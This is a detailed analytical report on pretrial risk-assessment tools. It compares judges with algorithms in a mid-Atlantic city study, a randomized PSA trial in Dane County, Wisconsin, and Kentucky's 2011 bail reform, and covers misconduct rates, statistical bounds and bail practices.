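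This problem affects the comparison between the judges and the tool less than the comparison with a lottery. At the tool's actual cutoff, the only missing outcomes are those of the 3,784 low-scoring defendants who stayed in jail. We can calculate from the study's published counts how risky these people would have to be for the judges to match the tool.

| Misconduct potential of the 3,784 | Tool's misconduct rate | Judges' misconduct rate | Gap (percentage points) |
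|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (the extrapolation) | 13.8% | 15.9% | 2.1 |
| 14% (the same as low scorers who got out) | 14.4% | 15.9% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 15.1% | 15.9% | 0.8 |
| 27% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |

This rough check covers the court as a whole and omits the study's adjustments for shifts and each judge's release rate, so its first row gives 2.1 points rather than 2.4. The judges match the tool only if the low scorers they kept in jail were almost as risky as the high scorers they released, whose misconduct rate was 29%. That is possible if the judges had very good private information. But the jailed low scorers had far fewer prior arrests than the released high scorers, and a misconduct rate between 14% and 20% if released seems more likely. The gap would then be nearer one point than two. If the average gap were one point and judges varied as much as before, about 70% of them would do worse than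 the tool.

Bounds don't require the line, but the simplest ones are too wide to help here, since they are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) describes tighter bounds that use the random assignment of judges.

Suppose one judge releases 95% of her defendants and 15% of those released commit misconduct. If the court released everyone, the misconduct rate would be at least 14.3%, the share of all her defendants who were released and committed misconduct. It would be at most 19.3%, if the 5% she jailed would all have committed misconduct too. A colleague releases 90%, of whom 17% commit misconduct, which gives a range of 15.3% to 25.3%. Since both judges see the same kinds of defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 15.3% and 19.3%.

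Kolesár and colleagues applied their method to New York City's bail data. Their bounds suggest that the people jailed there would have had a higher misconduct rate than those released, the reverse of the mid-Atlantic result. They also used the bounds to check an earlier study that had extrapolated from the same data. The bounds were only moderately wider than the range of that study's estimates, so extrapolation can work reasonably well, but the reversal in New York adds to the doubts about the 14.7% figure.

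Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the tool when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only to the most lenient judge at each cutoff and used bounds beyond that. The range is narrow because at least one judge usually released everybody at the lower cutoffs. This limits how wrong the line can be at its end, but the researchers still used it to estimate the rate at the most lenient judge's position.

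### Bail, conditions and advice

Whether a defendant can pay bail also affects how the study classifies the judge's decision. In 82% of the lenient overrides, the defendant got out by paying money bail. If these defendants had not paid the deposit, typically 10% of the bail, the study would have recorded that the judge followed the tool.

If defendants' savings are unrelated to their risk, money bail in effect randomly selects who gets out among those given bail. This pulls a judge's results toward those of random release, even if she predicts risk well. If riskier defendants find it easier to pay, her results could be worse than random. The researchers treat a high bail as a decision to detain and cite evidence that owing bail money doesn't change how people behave once they are out. This addresses the concern that bail might deter misconduct, but not that it changes who gets out. The city's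 misconduct might therefore fall if judges stopped using money bail, even if their predictions stayed the same.

As Kolesár and colleagues explain, comparing judges in this way assumes that they affect outcomes only through the decision to release or detain. But the mid-Atlantic judges could also order supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim. A judge who chose these conditions well could have a lower misconduct rate than a colleague who released the same people.

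In 31% of harsh overrides, the pretrial officer had advised the judge to depart from the tool, compared with 6% of cases in which the judge followed a recommendation to release. The study doesn't separate the judges' own mistakes from bad advice they accepted.

These features of the court limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Its judges decide mostly from a report, before hearing from anyone, so they have little chance to learn from a lawyer or a relative. Judges who hold longer hearings might gather more useful private information, or more noise. *Man and machine* also calls 62 judges a small sample and points out that good field studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States.

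### What the errors cost

Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the court kept its release rates but followed the tool's ranking, it would prevent about 300 offenses a year, which cost about $2.8 million. They used the lowest available cost for each type of offense, so they priced an offense against a person as an assault, not a murder.

Alternatively, the court could release everyone, which would free about 1,950 more people a year. The researchers estimate that this would be worth about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. They also point out that the misconduct rate would still be lower than it is now, but it would fall only because the court would be releasing so many more people. The number who commit misconduct would rise, by about 175 a year if the extrapolation is right. At about $9,300 per offense, the average in the first estimate, that would cost $1.6 million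 a year.

If the people in jail are instead as risky as the high scorers whom judges released, the added misconduct would cost about $5.3 million, still less than a tenth of the estimated benefit. The case for releasing more people therefore depends less on the doubtful 14.7% figure than on valuing each release at about $30,000 and assigning a low cost to violent offenses. It doesn't depend on the tool at all, since a court that releases everyone doesn't need to predict who is risky.

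## Which judges do better than the tool, and why

The average gap in the mid-Atlantic city is 2.4 points, but its judges differ widely. About 10% of them, or six of the 62, had lower misconduct rates than the tool would have had at the same release rates. This is an estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from none to about 14. If these judges are better at the job, a court might give them more freedom than their colleagues or teach others to decide as they do.

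### A difference that lasts

Among 62 judges, a few will have good records by luck. Angelova and colleagues tested for this by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, they used the earlier cases to predict how the judge would compare with the tool in the later ones. When they predicted that one judge would trail the tool by a point more than another, the first judge trailed it by 0.69 points more on average (standard error 0.27).

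The correlation between these predictions and the judges' true later performance is 0.64, after correcting for noise in the later results. Without the correction it is about 0.28, because a few hundred cases give a noisy measure of a judge's performance. The judges seem to differ in some lasting way, but the differences are hard to see in a single judge's record.

### How the researchers divided the judges

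Angelova and colleagues could not reliably grade individual judges, so they compared two groups. They estimated the probability that each judge does worse than the tool, given her record, and called the 43 judges with a probability of 90% or more "low-skill" and the other 19 "high-skill."

This dividing line is loose. A judge with an 85% chance of doing worse than the tool counts as high-skill. A judge with no record would start at about 90%, the share of all judges who do worse, so even slightly encouraging results could put her in the high-skill group. Only about six judges are likely to beat the tool, so most of the 19 probably do not.

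The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. But the researchers used these same results to form the groups, so luck has exaggerated the 5-point difference. The high-skill judges also heard fewer cases, an average of 416 each compared with 696 for the low-skill judges, and luck affects results more in a small caseload. "Better" and "worse" judges below mean these two groups.

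### Override habits and backgrounds

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the worse ones, so overriding less often does not explain their success. Both groups also released nearly the same share of defendants at each risk score. Where the recommendation changes from release to detain, release rates fell by 16 percentage points among the better judges and 13 among the worse ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.385).

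Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict performance either, but a police background did. Former officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 11.8), and their gap with the tool was 2.5 points worse than other judges' (standard error 0.7). The second result is too strong to dismiss as chance, even though testing this many traits will often turn up one apparent link that way.

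Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may accustom people to deciding fast, without weighing alternatives. Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue*, by a co-author of a study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, favors a different explanation for a related pattern. In that study, judges who had been police officers or prosecutors were about 4% more likely to order detention, and they set bail about 32% higher. Judges with longer law enforcement careers were not consistently harsher, so the career may attract severe people more than it makes people severe. However, the study measured harshness, and a harsh judge can still rank defendants well by risk.

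### Habits compared with actual decisions

The better and worse judges used the tool's own inputs in much the same way. Among defendants with the same score, judges in each group were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 12 inputs. Among defendants the tool would release, however, they did differ significantly on pending charges. Each pending charge lowered the chance of release by 3.4 points with the worse judges and hardly changed it with the better ones.

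To find out how much these habits affected misconduct, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs. They then estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the model had chosen whom to release, while keeping each judge's release rate the same. They repeated this with a model that also used facts from the pretrial report that the tool doesn't use, such as homelessness. The table gives the results in percentage points of misconduct, relative to the tool.

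| | Better judges | Worse judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | −1.5 | +3.5 | 5.0 |
| Part due to habits with the tool's inputs | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | −1.7 | +2.8 | 4.5 |
| Part due to habits with the inputs and the report | +0.1 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.7 | +2.5 | 4.2 |

The worse judges did worse than a model of their own decisions, as New York City's judges did in the earlier simulation, but the better judges outperformed theirs. Angelova and colleagues infer that private information helped the better judges and added noise to the others' decisions.

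That is plausible, but the remainder is whatever the models could not predict, which also includes luck, the effect of release conditions and who happened to be able to pay bail. Because the researchers sorted judges by their results, the two groups would have had different remainders even if no judge had any useful private information.

### Telephones, addresses and warnings

The pretrial report contains some of the private information, so the researchers could check how judges used it. The table shows how each fact changed a defendant's chance of release, in percentage points, compared with similar defendants with the same risk score.

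| Fact in the report | Better judges | Worse judges | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 | 0.07 |
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 | 0.02 |
| Violent charge involving an adult victim | −4.4 | −2.0 | 0.03 |
| Any aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 | 0.03 |

An aggravating factor is a warning that the pretrial officer adds, for example that the defendant threatens a victim. Such a warning could raise the chance of release in this comparison because it holds constant whether the officer recommended an override. That recommendation itself lowered the chance by 21 to 24 points in both groups.

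According to the researchers, a missing telephone number and an out-of-state address do little to predict misconduct, while violent charges and aggravating factors help predict it. They do not publish the figures behind this claim. If they are right, the worse judges gave too much weight to telephone numbers and addresses and too little to violent charges and aggravating factors.

These mistakes can't account for much of the 5-point gap. Only about 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address, so treating them as the better judges did would change about two decisions in 1,000. Adding all the facts from the report to the model explained only another 0.3 points.

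### Money bail and the judges' own accounts

The groups differed more in the release terms they set. At the same risk score, the worse judges were 9.9 points more likely to demand money bail (standard error 5.0). The better judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with a particular person, such as the victim.

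Money bail requires the judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report contains nothing about his finances. If she guesses wrong, a riskier defendant may go home while a safer one stays in jail, even though she ranked their risk correctly.

At the same risk score, defendants who got out by paying bail had a misconduct rate 4.6 percentage points higher under the worse judges than under the better ones. Among those released without paying, the gap was 2.9 points. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.238), but the gap among those who paid nothing suggests that misjudging what defendants can pay does not fully explain the worse judges' results.

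Between May 2021 and January 2022, after the period they studied, the researchers asked the judges how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to impose money bail. Eleven of the better judges and 17 of the worse ones completed the questions. The table shows the share who rated each factor above the median importance.

| Factor | Better judges | Worse judges |
|---|---|---|
| Financial resources | 73% | 35% |
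| Mental health | 64% | 24% |
| Substance abuse | 91% | 59% |
| Gender | 9% | 35% |
| Race | 0% | 12% |

The answers fit the court records, since a judge who thinks about addiction and poverty has reason to prefer treatment to bail. But the 12% for race represents two judges, and among the better judges, one more person giving an answer would change its figure by nine points. The judges were also describing how they thought they set bail, at least a year after the decisions in the study.

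### Prediction or prevention

Better release conditions could make a judge look like a better predictor, because the researchers' method counts any misconduct that treatment or supervision prevents as skill in choosing whom to release. But a rough calculation suggests that conditions cannot explain the whole 5-point difference. The better judges ordered supervision for about 13 more of every 100 defendants. Even if all 13 were among the 83 or so released, supervision would have to lower each one's chance of misconduct by more than 30 points to explain the difference, and the average released defendant's chance is only 16%. If treatment and no-contact orders are included, and nobody received two conditions, the better judges imposed conditions on about 31 more of every 100 defendants. Each condition would still have to lower the chance of misconduct by about 14 points, nearly eliminating it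 for an average defendant.

If half of the 5-point difference is luck, however, the required reduction is only about seven points, which is easier to believe, especially if judges impose conditions on the riskiest people they release. Supervision and treatment might therefore explain much of the better judges' real advantage.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the same private information can support both. A judge who notices that a defendant is addicted may predict his behavior more accurately and also choose a more useful condition. *Deterrence Effects*, a draft paper on supervised release in New York City, likewise notes that judges may assign supervision using facts that researchers cannot see and that differ from judge to judge. Randomly assigning supervision among similar released defendants would show how much misconduct it prevents, but the mid-Atlantic data contain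 no such experiment.

### After a violent arrest

Angelova and colleagues also looked for information that should not affect a judge's decisions. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. The arrest gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant, but it is a vivid reminder of what can go wrong after release.

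The researchers used an event study, which tracks an outcome before and after an event. They followed 51 judges for four shifts before and after the first such case, and the comparison included nine judges who never had one. Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 points (standard error 1.7). The mix of defendants had not changed enough to explain this. Harsh overrides rose by 5.2 points among people the tool would release, and the reaction mainly affected non-white defendants.

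Release rates were lowest in the second shift and had recovered by the fourth. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the worse judges' release rate was down about 12 percentage points at its lowest. Over the four shifts, their rate fell by an average of 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate rose by 0.2. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is suggestive (p = 0.064).

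The extra detention brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The misconduct rate among released defendants fell by 0.1 percentage points, but the standard error was 2.5 points, so a real improvement could have gone undetected. If the additional people jailed had a 40% chance of misconduct, for example, detaining them would have lowered the rate by less than two points. The quick recovery is better evidence of an overreaction, because a judge who had learned something useful about risk would have kept using it.

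This reaction can explain only part of the worse judges' poor results, because it lasted only a few shifts, while the difference between judges persisted across both halves of the period.

### Before an election

Judges might decide more carefully if they expected the public to hold them responsible. The Center for Effective Government reports that 87% of the roughly 10,000 state appellate and trial judges face voters at some point. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested whether competitive partisan elections improve how judges use a risk tool. They compared 17 judges up for reelection in 2017 with 38 who were not, using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019.

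Shortly before the vote, the judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that electoral scrutiny will not make judges use the tool more effectively.

The timing strongly suggests that the judges were responding to voters. The misconduct result is less informative, because the tool recommended detention in only 20% of cases. If judges lowered their release rate for these defendants by 10 percentage points, they would jail two more people per 100 defendants. Even if 30% of those people would have committed misconduct, that would prevent only 0.6 cases. A study with 17 such judges could easily miss a change that small, so the result does not show that following the tool was useless.

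### Finding the better judges in time

A court that wanted to give its best judges more discretion would have to identify them from limited records. In half of the study period, about 20 months, an average judge heard some 300 cases. Suppose, as before, that the judges' true gaps with the tool follow a bell curve centered on 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. With a correlation of 0.64, predictions from the first half would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (0.64 × 1.9). A judge's prediction would have to be two standard deviations better than average before the court could expect her to beat the tool. Only about 2% of judges, or one or two of the 62, would qualify.

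The court could be more confident about which judges should not get extra discretion. A judge with a predicted gap of 5 points is almost certain to be worse than the tool. But the predictions would rate nearly every other judge as worse than the tool too, including most of the six or so who are better. A police background might justify checking a judge's record sooner, but no trait in the study identifies a judge who deserves more discretion.

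A court also cannot learn about a judge's overrides if it forbids them from her first day. It could ask her to record what she would have done, then release everyone the tool recommends releasing. After a year or two, it would know whether the people she wanted to detain had committed misconduct. It would not learn how the people she would have released against the tool's advice would have behaved. The arrangement might also be illegal where the law requires the judge to make the decision.

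Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they release and adding the better judges' most useful information to the tool. Their study tested none of these changes. If supervision and treatment account for much of the better judges' success, a court could encourage every judge to use them without first working out which judges predict best.

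## The Wisconsin trial: judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study could see the tool's scores, so that study can't show how they would have decided without them. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of first hearings and decided the other half without it. The scores changed some of his decisions but did not detectably reduce missed court dates or new arrests. A court that followed every PSA recommendation would have imposed more needless cash bail than he did.

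### How the trial worked

The county, which includes Madison, ran the trial with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that hearings lasted three to seven minutes and took place in a courtroom attached to the jail. The defendant appeared in person, and a prosecutor and a public defender spoke. Jason Hanson, a court commissioner who does a judge's work at this stage, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings.

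Hanson's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment up front. The county rarely tried to collect the amount of a signature bond. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail is so burdensome that nobody seems to have used it, so a judge who wanted to keep a defendant in jail had to set cash bail at more than the defendant could raise. State law allowed judges to set cash bail only to secure the defendant's return to court, and Hanson mostly considered the risk that the defendant would not appear.

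The case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. If it was even, court staff printed the PSA report for the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. The printout also gave a recommendation from the county's Decision Making Framework, a local table that combines the scores with other information. A clerk assigned the case numbers as charges came in, and no official could think of a way to manipulate them. The two groups had similar ages, charges and risk scores, as they should if the assignment was effectively random.

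The first 12 of the trial's 30 months produced 2,262 hearings, half in each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze 1,891 first-arrest cases from that year. They say these are about 40% of the cases enrolled, which implies that the full trial had roughly 5,000 cases.

### What the judge did with the printout

The researchers knew what the PSA would have recommended in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

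| PSA recommendation | Judge's order | Cases, PSA withheld | Cases, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

When the judge couldn't see the PSA, his orders differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases. These differences were not overrides, because he didn't know what the PSA recommended. When he could see the recommendation, he rejected it in 24% of cases. The reduction of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is too large to dismiss as chance, but most of the disagreement remained. He overrode 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

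The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the PSA made him neither more lenient nor stricter overall, but it did change who got which order. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final results and gives the orders for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest.

| Order | PSA shown | PSA withheld |
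|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Most of the shift was therefore from signature bonds to small cash bail. In the first year's data, however, defendants with a score of 2 got more signature bonds.

When Hanson saw the printout, defendants with the PSA's violence flag received signature bonds 15 percentage points less often, yet he told the researchers that he paid the flag little attention. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have reacted instead to the printout's clearer account of the defendant's record. The staff who prepared it sometimes searched more thoroughly than the prosecutors did. The trial therefore tests the effect of a better criminal history as well as a risk score.

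The interim report also says that the PSA made bail amounts more uniform, cutting their variance by about half. This is weak evidence, because a few very large sums can dominate a variance. The largest bail was $1 million, and two more orders of that size in the group without the PSA would be enough to explain the whole difference.

An earlier analysis of the first-year cases, by several of the same researchers, also found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behavior. It found tentative signs that the PSA made him more lenient with women and stricter with men rated risky.

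### Whether his decisions improved

Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked him in December 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have no effect, he said he would be "astonished." The county began using the PSA in all in-custody cases the next month, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019). The trial's final results came four years later.

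In those results, 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it had a new arrest. Danser and colleagues also report no significant difference in missed court dates, new violent arrests or days in jail. Their summary gives no confidence intervals, but with about 2,500 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in new arrests would run from roughly 1.5 points fewer with the PSA to 3.5 points more, which makes a large reduction unlikely. In the first-year data, the interval for missed court dates extended about 3.5 points in either direction, and the interval for time in jail ran from 10.5 days fewer to 2.9 days more.

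Seeing the PSA could have led the judge to jail fewer people needlessly without changing the arrest rate, so Ben-Michael and colleagues count needless cash bail as well as mistaken releases. Random assignment lets them estimate the change in both errors, because the two groups should contain about the same number of harmless people. The judge granted the same number of signature bonds in each group, so every mistaken release he avoided with the PSA would also mean about one fewer needless cash bail. Whether the PSA helped him therefore hardly depends on which error is worse.

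Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either type of error or in the total for any of the three outcomes. We can use the published counts to estimate roughly how large a change could have gone undetected in the first-year data.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Approximate 95% margin for the change in total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 18% | ±6.5 points |
| New arrest | 25% | ±7 points |
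| New violent arrest | 5% | ±5 points |

The margins assume that people with signature bonds had average outcome rates. Adjusting for defendants' records would narrow the margins somewhat, but they are still wide. An analysis of the first year could easily have missed a change of four points, which is the estimated effect of following the tool in the mid-Atlantic city.

### Why the PSA might have made no difference

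Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score. But this comparison probably understates the PSA's accuracy. High scorers got cash bail more often, so they may have had fewer days out of jail in which to miss a hearing, and the judge may have released the safest of them.

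The other explanation is that bail hardly affected behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with, for example, a low cash bail. The rest would behave the same way under either order. If so, even a perfect prediction would do little to help the judge prevent misbehavior through the choice of bail.

This estimate also gives reason to doubt how Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after getting a signature bond, even if he pays and is arrested anyway, a limitation they acknowledge. If 25% of defendants would be arrested on a signature bond, and cash bail would prevent arrest for only 5% of defendants, then four in five of the cash bails counted as correct would not prevent an arrest.

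Some features of the trial could also have made differences between the two groups harder to detect. Hanson thought he became better at guessing the scores he couldn't see, which would make the groups more alike. A defendant arrested more than once might have had a case in each group, though limiting the analysis to first arrests reduces that problem.

The method assumes that the PSA affects a defendant's behavior only through the bail decision, which is doubtful here. The county told defendants they were in a study, and the judge usually mentioned the PSA aloud when he announced his decision. Supervision could also differ, because when the judge didn't specify a level, the pretrial office used the level on the printout if he had seen the PSA and its own judgment if he had not. Differences in supervision could therefore have hidden an improvement or a decline in his bail decisions.

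### What the PSA would have done alone

The PSA did not decide any of the trial's cases, so its errors can only be bounded. For example, the judge decided 943 cases without it. Following the PSA in those cases would have meant requiring cash from 195 people to whom he gave signature bonds, and their outcomes are on record. It would also have meant giving signature bonds to 89 people from whom he required cash, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with signature bonds. Suppose 49 of the 195 were arrested again, matching the average rate of 25%. The PSA's errors, compared with the judge's, would then fall between two extremes.

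| | If none of the 89 would be arrested | If all 89 would be arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | 57 more | 146 more |
| Mistaken signature bonds | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

Even under the assumption most favorable to the PSA, it imposes 57 more needless cash bails than the judge, or six per 100 cases. It might make more or fewer mistaken releases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real outcomes, using tighter bounds that combine both halves of the trial. The PSA alone imposed significantly more needless cash bail, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant.

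The ranking therefore depends on ℓ, which measures how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a mistaken release. In the left-hand column, the PSA does worse than the judge if 57ℓ is greater than 49, that is, if ℓ is above 0.86. In the right-hand column, it does worse whatever ℓ is. So these data could show that the judge did better, but no value of ℓ would make them show that the PSA did.

The published thresholds also allow for sampling error. The figure for new arrests comes from the 2025 *PNAS* version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, and the other two come from the 2024 version.

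| Outcome | Value of ℓ above which the judge is better |
|---|---|
| Missed court | 0.66 |
| New arrest | 1.78 |
| New violent arrest | 0.22 |

The judge is the better choice if we consider a needless cash bail exactly as bad as a missed court date, but if we consider it exactly as bad as a new arrest, these data don't show which choice is better.

The judge beats the PSA most easily on violent arrests because they are rare. If about 5% of defendants would be arrested for violence, giving everyone a signature bond would produce errors in only 5% of cases. The judge demanded cash in 25% of cases, and following the PSA would have required it in 36%, so at least 20% of his decisions and 31% of the PSA's would be errors. Demanding cash less often therefore leads to fewer errors here, even with no skill at identifying dangerous defendants.

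The judge may not have known when to override the PSA, even though he outperformed it overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared his errors with and without the PSA, separately for cases where it recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no significant improvement in either group and conclude that he did not necessarily override the PSA correctly.

They also searched for the cases in which a court should show the judge the PSA. The best rule they found would show it only when the violence flag was present and both other scores were fairly high. This rule would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

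### A language model in place of the PSA

The researchers also had Llama 3, an open language model, choose between cash bail and release in each case. They gave it the PSA's inputs and set it to always return the same answer to the same prompt. Like the PSA, it would have imposed far more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in mistaken releases.

This is a limited test of what a language model could do. Llama 3 is much weaker than the models of 2026. It had no information about the alleged incident, whereas the judge had read a police affidavit and heard from two lawyers. The researchers also did not adjust the model's strictness to match the judge's, so its result has the same weakness as the PSA's.

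### Why the trial and the city study seem to disagree

The tool did better than about 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County, at least for people who consider needless cash bail a serious error. Showing the Dane County judge the PSA made no difference, which is easy to reconcile with the city study because judges can fail to use good advice well. The tool's worse performance on its own in Dane County is harder to reconcile with that study.

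The studies used different cutoffs. The trial tested the PSA's recommendations as officials had written them, which called for cash bail much more often than the judge did. The city study adjusted the tool's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so it tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. The PSA could rank defendants better than Hanson and still do worse in the Dane County comparison, because its recommendations were stricter.

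But the city's tool would probably have passed the Dane County test too. It recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the judges released 82.8%. By the study's estimates, following every recommendation would have led to about 17 more releases and about 15 fewer cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants. The contrast therefore comes largely from Dane County's strict recommendations, which officials could relax without changing the PSA's scores.

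The trial can't show how the PSA would perform if officials raised its cutoff until it required cash as often as the judge did. The PSA would then require cash from *n* people he had released and release *n* people from whom he had required cash. If *b* people in the first group were arrested after he released them, the PSA would prevent those arrests. It could add anywhere from 0 to *n* arrests in the second group, whose behavior on a signature bond is unknown. The net change in arrests would lie between −*b* and *n* − *b*, a range that always includes zero. Combining the two halves of the trial would probably narrow this range only a little. The city study narrowed its range by extrapolating across judges, which isn't possible here because the trial had only one judge.

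The tools may also differ in quality. The city's tool clearly distinguished riskier defendants from safer ones. If the PSA distinguished them as poorly in Dane County as the final results suggest, it might do worse than a competent judge at any cutoff.

Hanson may also be an unusually good judge. By the city study's estimate, about one judge in ten beats the tool, and a trial with one judge can't show whether he is typical. He also heard from both lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from a written report.

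The trial classifies decisions by what the judge ordered, while the city study classifies them by whether the defendant got out of jail. Most of the lenient overrides in the city study involved defendants who paid bail, and the trial's method would count those bail orders as following a recommendation to detain.

The difference in strictness is the best established of these explanations, because it is visible in the counts of recommendations and orders. The others are plausible, but neither study can measure how much they matter.

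### A study that could settle it

Researchers could start by reclassifying the mid-Atlantic cases according to what the judge ordered. If most of the judges' disadvantage disappeared, defendants' ability to pay would explain much of it. In Dane County, analyzing all 30 months would narrow the estimates but would not reveal how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Greiner and colleagues mention three more PSA trials in another state, which assign the score by defendant instead of by hearing. Trials like these can add judges and keep a returning defendant in the same group, but if a judge makes every decision, the same outcomes will still be missing.

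A court with many judges could fill that gap with a lottery. Each judge would see the score and record a decision. When a judge wanted to detain someone the tool would release, the lottery would give that defendant a 50 percent chance of release without money bail. Researchers could then compare the misconduct of those released by lottery with that of people released without money bail through lenient overrides. If the lottery group committed less misconduct, the tool would have ranked the two groups better than the judges did.

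Such a study need not be large. If 29% of the people released by lenient overrides committed misconduct, as in the city, and 20% of the other group did, a study with about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The mid-Atlantic court detained about 90 people a month whom its tool would have released, so the lottery would supply 350 in about eight months. The main obstacle is that the law would have to permit the release of someone a judge wanted to detain. Kentucky already releases some defendants without waiting for a judge, but releasing them after a judge has objected would go further.

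## Kentucky: what happened when release became the recommended default

Kentucky has tried two ways of getting more people out of jail before trial. In 2011 its legislature recommended release without money bail for most defendants but let judges refuse. Two years later its courts began releasing some defendants automatically, without a judge's decision. The recommendation changed many bail orders, but it got few additional people out of jail, and more defendants missed court. By 2016 judges had returned more than halfway to their earlier bail practices. Automatic release reduced jail time much more, though it also led to more missed hearings.

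### House Bill 463

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade in which Kentucky's incarcerated population had grown sharply. Pretrial officers already scored defendants on the state's points scale, but they did not have to mention the result when they telephoned a judge. The bill required them to report the risk level during the call. It also tied that level to a recommended action for the first time, advising judges to ask for no money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. An order requiring $500 from a moderate-risk defendant therefore became a harsh override, though it would have contradicted no recommendation a month earlier.

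Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than one million Kentucky cases to find out what changed.

| | Before the bill | After the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants released on non-financial terms | 35% | 57% |
| Moderate-risk defendants released on non-financial terms | 15% | 31% |
| All defendants who missed court | 7.6% | 9.6% |

The first two rows show a big change in bail orders, but they also imply that judges made harsh overrides for about 43% of low-risk defendants and 69% of moderate-risk defendants. These rates can't be compared directly with the 12% of release recommendations that the mid-Atlantic judges overrode. The mid-Atlantic figure counts people who stayed in jail, while Stevenson's figures count release terms, so the 69% includes moderate-risk defendants who posted bail the same afternoon.

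The effect on jail detention was much smaller. The share of all defendants who got out within three days rose by about 4 percentage points. Most of the people who received easier terms would probably have found the money quickly anyway.

The bill did not reduce misconduct either. Rearrests did not fall, and missed court dates rose by more than the extra releases can easily explain. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 40 more were released within three days and about 20 more missed court. If those 40 accounted for the whole increase, half of them would have missed a hearing. That is hard to believe, because *Disparate Justice*, a report by the Kentucky research group KyPolicy, puts the appearance rate at 79% for released defendants overall and 63% for those at the highest risk of missing court. Some of the increase probably came from people who would have been released under either system but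 now had no money to lose by missing court.

The bill, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This could have kept some of the mildest cases out of jail and left judges with a riskier group of defendants, so any before-and-after comparison of these figures has to allow for it.

### The early reports of success

Officials first reported the opposite result. The *Kentucky Pretrial Services Legislative Impact Report*, a July 2012 notice, summarizes a study in which the state's pretrial agency compared the year before the bill with the year after it and found that pretrial failures had decreased as supervised releases increased. Later reports credited the PSA, which replaced Kentucky's own scale in July 2013, with cutting crime.

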